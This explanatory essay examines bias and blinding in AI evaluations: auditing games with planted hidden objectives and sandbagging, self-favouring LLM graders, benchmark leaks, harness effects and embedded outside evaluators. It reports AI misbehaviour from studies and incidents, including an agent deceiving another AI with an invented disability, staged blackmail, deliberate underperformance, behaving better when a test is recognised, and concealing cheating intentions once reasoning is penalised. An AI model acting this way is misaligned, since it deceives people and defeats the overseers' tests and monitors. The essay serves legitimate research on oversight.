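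The two sides disagree most about mentalistic language. One researcher accepted the comparison of a model to an actor but argued that it supports such language. If a model plays a character, it makes sense to talk about what the character believes and wants, and the helpful assistant is the character most users meet. Another researcher added that deception is hard to define without beliefs, because a deceiver tries to make someone believe something the deceiver does not. Neither reply shows that a character's behaviour in one story predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can test that without agreeing on vocabulary if a scorer records what the model did, such as whether it copied a file, before anyone decides what to call it.

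Caution about interpreting behaviour can also go too far. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that an absurd consequence follows from the rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. As a made-up example, suppose an ability requires a feature that a model has a 50 per cent chance of having, and 40 per cent of models with the feature have the ability. The chance that the model has the ability is then 20 per cent. Suppose also that, for a model known to have the feature, passing a test would raise the chance of having the ability from 40 to 80 per cent. If passing is no evidence of the ability, the overall chance must stay at 20 per cent, so passing has to lower the chance that the model has the feature from 50 to 25 per cent. Failing the test would then be evidence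 that the model has the feature.

Summerfield and colleagues, who wrote after Rushing, do not propose this rule. They ask for tests in which scheming and a more mundane explanation predict different results, and Rushing's argument gives no reason to skip such tests. It does count against dismissing all behavioural evidence until someone has a complete theory.

Newer work meets some of their requests. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies test conditions separately to find out when models scheme voluntarily, whether they can scheme with guidance, and whether scheming in their written reasoning leads to action. This is much closer to a controlled experiment than a single alarming scenario is. But the models tested include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and another language model simulates the responses of the tools they use. Using the same simulator for every model makes comparisons fairer,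 but the situations are still artificial.

Other researchers found nearly 700 incidents in ordinary use between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Common Dreams. In one, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code told Google's Gemini that a user had a hearing impairment, to get it to transcribe a YouTube video. Cases like this are harder to dismiss as products of a researcher's script. But people are more likely to report a strange conversation than a dull one, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing the total number of conversations. A user may also have suggested the excuse, so someone would need to read the whole exchange to check.

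### Writing down the plan first

Summerfield and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. They note that some AI researchers have already preregistered parts of their analysis. They also mention adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. Finally, they want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions.

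Preregistration is especially useful with language models because trying another prompt takes so little effort. If a team tests 20 scenarios that have no real effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving a "significant" result, the chance of at least one such result is 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. A team that publishes only the significant results will seem to have found an effect, even if every scorer was blind.

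A useful preregistration plan would name the model version and fix the prompts, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the point at which the team will stop. Red-teamers have to improvise to find a failure, so they can explore freely first, then register what they found and test it on new variations of the scenario. Preregistration limits what researchers can change after seeing the results, but a scorer could still read an ambiguous answer as a threat, so a study may also need blind scoring.

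### Comparing answers without names

Blind scoring is easiest to arrange when people compare two models' answers to the same question. On Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the voter cannot use them to favour a company.

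The site turns votes into ratings like those used in chess. If model A's rating is R_A and model B's is R_B, A's expected share of the votes, ignoring ties, is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead should therefore get about 64 per cent of the votes.

Even when a model's name is hidden, a regular visitor may recognise its style, and voters who do not recognise it may still prefer long, well-formatted or flattering answers. In 2024 the site introduced ratings that adjust statistically for length and formatting. The adjustment helps but is imperfect, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

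Companies can also gain an advantage before the public sees a rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. It argued that a company could inflate its score by testing many variants and publishing only the best. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, saying they published a score only for the model a company released, not simply the highest score from its private tests. Some of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, which makes competing models.

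The effect of selection depends on why the top variant came first. If all 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of ten points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average through luck alone. Fresh votes after release would remove that error, but if the company had found the variant whose style most pleased voters, its advantage would remain because voters would still like the style.

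The company may also release a different model from the one it tested. Blind voters put Llama 4 in second place, but they were judging an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download.

### Graders that recognise their own writing

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often ask a language model to compare the answers instead. Removing the names may not blind this grader, because it may recognise its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own text from that of other models or people 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also found that models trained to recognise their own writing better favoured it more.

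Recognition may not fully explain why graders prefer their own answers. A model writes text that it finds predictable, and it may give high marks to predictable text whoever wrote it. A grader may also be right to prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used tasks with answers that could be checked, such as mathematics. Better models tended to be better judges, but they still sometimes preferred their own wrong answers. Graders did this less often when they reasoned at length before deciding.

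Suppose two models are equally good, but each prefers its own answer in 60 of 100 comparisons. The first model seems to win by 60 to 40 when it is the grader, and the second seems to win by the same margin when it grades. Averaging the two results correctly gives a tie only because the biases happen to be equal. A third model is a better grader if it did not learn from the outputs of either. Each pair of answers should also appear in both orders, since a grader may favour whichever comes first.

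Some graders have to know the right answer. The grader in Chandak's alternative to multiple choice needs it, as did the experimenter who checked the slips in Washoe's slide test. But a grader of AI answers does not need to know which model wrote an answer, or which model the researchers hope will win.

### Teams search for a planted objective

Unlike graders, who are given a question to judge, auditors looking for unwanted behaviour in a model have to decide what to ask, and may find only what they expect. Researchers at Anthropic therefore tested auditors by planting a hidden objective in a model for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their errors. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers, and training steers the language model towards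 high scores. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks's group had trained it. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data uncovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed.

Only one team had the restricted access, and it might have been less skilled or less lucky, so the result does not prove that access caused the difference. A better comparison would randomly assign many teams to each kind of access, but auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test.

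AI agents can play again, because each run starts without any memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts at 13 per cent would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time, so the gain did not require any agent to improve. The pooled system did have to pick out the right finding without a checker.

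These figures may overstate the agents' ability because the researchers developed the agents on the same game, although they took precautions against overfitting. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model, which lets outsiders repeat the work. But a newer language model's training data may include descriptions of the game, in which case an auditing agent built on that model would no longer be blind.

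### Fourteen behaviours instead of one

Testing on a single hidden objective cannot show which auditing methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess it.

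An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour each time. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, decided whether any guess matched. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue. These figures would have been lower if the agent had been allowed only one guess.

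Some tools made the agent worse by giving it expectations. When it could read summaries of conversations that another program, Petri, had held with the model, its overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. Agents that read the summaries asked the model far fewer questions of their own, and half of them followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. The summaries did help the agent find a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but made it less likely to find a concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60).

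This resembles an expectancy effect, though the agent's error was more in where it looked than in how it judged what it saw. Having the auditor complete its first round of investigation before seeing earlier findings would prevent this. It could then read the summaries and look for anything missed.

### Models with nothing to hide

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so an auditor who always suspected one would always be right. A test of false alarms has to include models without the behaviour the auditors are looking for, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The three that did not sandbag could have strange but harmless habits, to confuse the auditors. A second team, of three or four people, had to say which models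 were sandbagging and on which tests.

Taylor and colleagues set the conditions for winning in advance. The auditors had to give every sandbagger at least a 90 per cent chance of being one and no innocent model more than 50 per cent, and a referee had to find their evidence clear enough. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by calling every model a sandbagger.

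The auditors did not learn their first-round results before the second round, so they could not use them to correct their guesses. Afterwards, both teams worked together with the answers known and found other methods that looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won. People who already know which model to identify can keep adjusting a method until it picks that one.

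Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported better results on an easier test, using models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This supports the claim that such an audit would catch open sabotage, but two benign models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably. A method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time.

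### From planted behaviours to ordinary models

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an auditor should find, which they don't in an ordinary audit. They can therefore measure how often auditors find the behaviour, how often they report ones that aren't there, and which tools help. These measurements are limited because planting can also make a behaviour easier or harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside a model, which may make it easier to find than a tendency that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues found detection harder in one respect, because their sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it and so left no plan in their written reasoning for an auditor to read.

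Even within *AuditBench*, the results depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across the tools, the agent found 51.3 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It found 22.2 per cent in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess.

That difference matters when an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing. Suppose one model in five has a hidden behaviour and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 51 per cent of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour from 20 to about 11 per cent. If it detects 22 per cent, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the rate for an ordinary model, or whether either is close.

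Audits can also look artificial to the model being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how closely Petri's conversations resembled real use. Giving the auditing program real instructions, tools and code raised its "realism win rate" from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. If a win means that a judge found the audit more realistic than a real conversation, a perfect imitation would score 50 per cent. The change did not significantly alter how often the models cheated on their tasks, so the artificial setting may not have affected the result much here. A model trained to hide something might respond differently, in which case the auditor would need to seem like a real user as well as not know the expected result.

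## AI systems tested by the people who trained them

A tester who does not know the answer cannot leak it during the test, but a language model may have learned it long before. The test may have been in its training data, and its developer may have trained it in how to behave and what to say about itself. The developer often also runs the tests and reports the scores, whereas Pepperberg had her parrot Alex tested by people who had never taught him the topic.

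### Test items in the training data

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text that models learn from, and a model can then answer from memory. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because the same question may still appear in translation or with different names and numbers.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned about a thousand new problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems than on the public ones, although the most advanced models showed little difference.

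This was a transfer test, like showing Alex a pink woollen pompom. Such tests are easier to arrange for animals than for AI models, because a laboratory knows most of what its animals have seen. Animals also cannot pass the questions on to each other, so Washoe could not tell Tatu which slides to expect. A company that keeps the questions put to one model can train the next one on them.

A held-out test is meant to prevent this by keeping its items out of training and away from developers. One current example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize that tests how well people and machines work out unfamiliar rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version has 120 tasks in a "semi-private" set and another 120 in a private one.

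Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses for a competition. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. These models run on their companies' computers, so it has to send the tasks there. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires each company to agree not to keep the data. It accepts that some tasks may leak anyway, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. AI companies are among its donors, but it gives them no privileged access to either set. A panel of outside academics, including Melanie Mitchell, reviews the policy.

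ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks and treats a narrowing gap between them as a possible sign of a leak. That makes sense when the public tasks are easier, as they were in the first version of the benchmark. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, the public tasks are harder, so a leak of semi-private tasks should widen the gap.

By contrast, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public tasks (13.3 per cent) than the official leaderboard shows for the semi-private set (7.8 per cent). The model may have seen tasks like the public ones in training. But the public set has only 25 tasks, and the 5.5-point difference is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize allows when it checks outside submissions.

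Even if test puzzles are kept completely secret, they may not be new to the model in any important way. A company can write thousands of puzzles in the style of the public ones and train its model on them. The model may then do well on the secret puzzles because it has learned that kind of puzzle. This is a real ability, but it may not extend to problems that nobody trained the model to solve.

### Two scores for the same model

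The test setup can change a score even if no test item has leaked. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who completed the same level. A program called a harness passes information between the model and the game.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, on the semi-private games with two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, called the "Provider Adapter", used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

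| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the harness changed the score by 36 points (max) or 45 points (high). Under its policy, ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences in the last column mean little. All 12 runs also cost more than the policy's $10,000 limit, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

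OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

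This resembles the problem with the dogs that failed to track a hidden reward because of the way the experimenter moved it. It is not a Clever Hans effect, since neither harness reveals the answers. The standard harness makes the games partly a test of note-taking. People who played them could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface.

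TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a large improvement on Sol's score.

### What a model says about its own states

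Keeping test items secret cannot help with a question such as "Are you conscious?", because nobody knows the correct answer and every tester is therefore already blind to it. Besides the truth, a model's answer can reflect the many things people have written about their inner lives and the developer's decisions about how the model should describe itself. Either influence could produce a confident yes or a confident no.

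In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test that removes the first source. Developers would isolate a system from human talk of consciousness while they built it, then test whether it could make sense of ideas such as leaving its body or surviving its own death. A system that grasped these ideas without having read about them could not simply be repeating what people say. Schneider and Turner did not treat failure as evidence against consciousness, since babies and most animals would fail too.

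This test requires keeping the whole subject of consciousness out of the training data, which is hard to do. Models trained on text from the internet have already been exposed to writing about consciousness. A developer could train a new model on filtered text, but ordinary language refers to pain, hope and dreams so often that light filtering would leave plenty to copy. Heavy filtering might remove the words the system needs to answer. A system might also pass without feeling anything, because it could reason about changing bodies from the fact that a program can move from one computer to another.

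Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews, two philosophers who work on animal minds, described the underlying difficulty in 2023 as the "gaming problem". A system that has learned from human writing can reproduce the behaviour that people take as a sign of feeling, even if it feels nothing and does not intend to deceive anyone. Such behaviour is better evidence in an animal, because a lame chicken that prefers food containing a painkiller has not learned from human writing what counts as a sign of pain. Birch and Andrews therefore want evidence about how an AI system works inside, as well as what it says.

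### Planted thoughts

A researcher can check some of a model's statements about its internal states by creating those states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes such experiments, which he ran at Anthropic in 2025. He identified the pattern of activity inside a model that represented a concept, such as trumpets. He then added that pattern while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Lindsey knew the right answer because he had chosen the concept, and the text of the conversation did not contain it.

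According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and less advanced models did much worse. Lindsey also ran control trials, asking the same question but planting nothing. A model that always claimed to notice a thought would fail these. Opus 4.1 made no false claims in 100 control trials, which suggests that its true rate of false claims is no more than about 3 per cent.

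A correct report is therefore reasonably good evidence that a concept was present, but a denial is very weak evidence that none was. Suppose a researcher plants a concept in half of the trials, and the model detects it in 20 per cent of those and never raises a false alarm. When the model reports nothing, the chance that the researcher planted a concept falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", as VentureBeat reported. The models also often added details about their experience that nobody could verify.

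Outside researchers have since repeated the experiment on large open models, whose internals anyone can examine. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) confirm that these models can detect that something unusual has happened. But the models often cannot tell what it was, and they tend to guess common, concrete things such as an apple. Wrong guesses also came sooner than right ones. The models seem to be noticing a disturbance more than reading their own thoughts.

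Guessing also complicates the scoring. A model that outputs "apple" whenever it detects a disturbance will be right each time the researcher happens to plant the concept of apples. Counting how often it outputs "apple" for other planted concepts would show how many of its correct answers to discount.

These experiments partly avoid the gaming problem, because a model can't learn from human writing which concept a researcher will plant on a given trial. Lindsey also told the publication Transformer that the ability had emerged without training on the task. If a developer did train a model on it, the model might detect planted concepts far more reliably, but its other statements about itself would not become more trustworthy. Detecting a disturbance also doesn't require feelings, since a car can detect low oil pressure.

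### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. It differs from cueing because the model detects the test rather than the answer. Recognising a mathematics exam does not solve the problems, but the distinction is much smaller in a test of behaviour. A model that realises researchers are checking whether it will blackmail someone can easily work out what they hope to see. Using a blind tester does not help here, because the model can still recognise that it is being tested.

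In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

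A model's ability to detect a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. The two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways. For instance, the model might be more likely to write that a scenario looks artificial in runs where it would have behaved well anyway.

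Two other studies from 2025 offer better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with that awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor, but it was probably aware more often, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

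By February 2026 the problem was interfering with ordinary safety testing. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model commented on being tested so often that Apollo thought it could conclude little without much more work. Kissane's coding audits suggested, however, that an artificial setting does not always change the result.

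More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but they may only work until models get better at spotting them. Evaluators can also study records of real use, which contain no test to recognise. Usually only the developer has these records, so outsiders need access to the company as well as to the model.

### Outside evaluators in the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly worked on terms set by the developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Outside reviewers could still be critical, as when METR (2026) concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey.

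In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei admitted a basic weakness in Anthropic's long reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) reports that evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India) reports that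 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

Anthropic has since kept much of its promise. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but not veto findings, and METR could publicly object to redactions. Another evaluator, SecureBio, had less access and needed approval to publish.

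An evaluator can have access to a company's systems without being independent of the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator who hopes to keep a client may expect a good result as strongly as a student who hopes his rat is bright.

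OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo has a team of six for four months. METR had proposed a broader survey, but its agreement lets it examine misbehaviour in one large training run, where it can set its own priorities. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

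Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangements would make it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also know the company from the inside, and the restrictions they object to are in the published terms.

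Even these limited agreements allow checks that are impossible from outside. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers during real internal use, rather than in a staged scenario. It will also see some of the training data and the records of how OpenAI intervened in training. An evaluator with that access could look for test items in the data, or check whether a model's reassuring answers about itself came from training.

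Embedded evaluators are not blind, however, because they know what the company claims and which findings would cause it trouble. A team that spends months in the company's office may also come to share its assumptions. Whoever scores the evidence could still do so without knowing which model or training method it came from.

The pledges are also voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

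### Reasoning that the graders do not see

Developers can also protect evidence by keeping it out of training. For example, a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. This reasoning is useful as evidence partly because the model has not been trained to make it look good. If a developer rewards innocent-looking reasoning, the model may learn to produce it even when it cheats.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could pass the checks by cheating. A second model caught the cheating by reading the first model's reasoning. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the first model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

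OpenAI says that the graders it uses in training do not see a model's written reasoning. Like the observers' separate records in Washoe's slide test, this keeps one source of evidence from influencing another. But the separation may be incomplete, because the graders see the final answers, and a model that learns to sound innocent there may start to reason in the same style. Later models may also learn from published descriptions of how researchers monitor reasoning. Young's hint experiment also showed that a model's explanation can seem complete but leave out what influenced the model.

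An outsider can read a model's reasoning but cannot tell from it how the developer treated that reasoning in training. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR would need the training records to confirm that no grader had used it in training. ARC Prize had less information about its best run with GPT-6 Astra, because the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved was in a form ARC Prize could not read.

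The practice also affects measurements of evaluation awareness, because researchers often count how many times a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. A developer who penalised such remarks would lower the count, but the model might still recognise tests as well as before.
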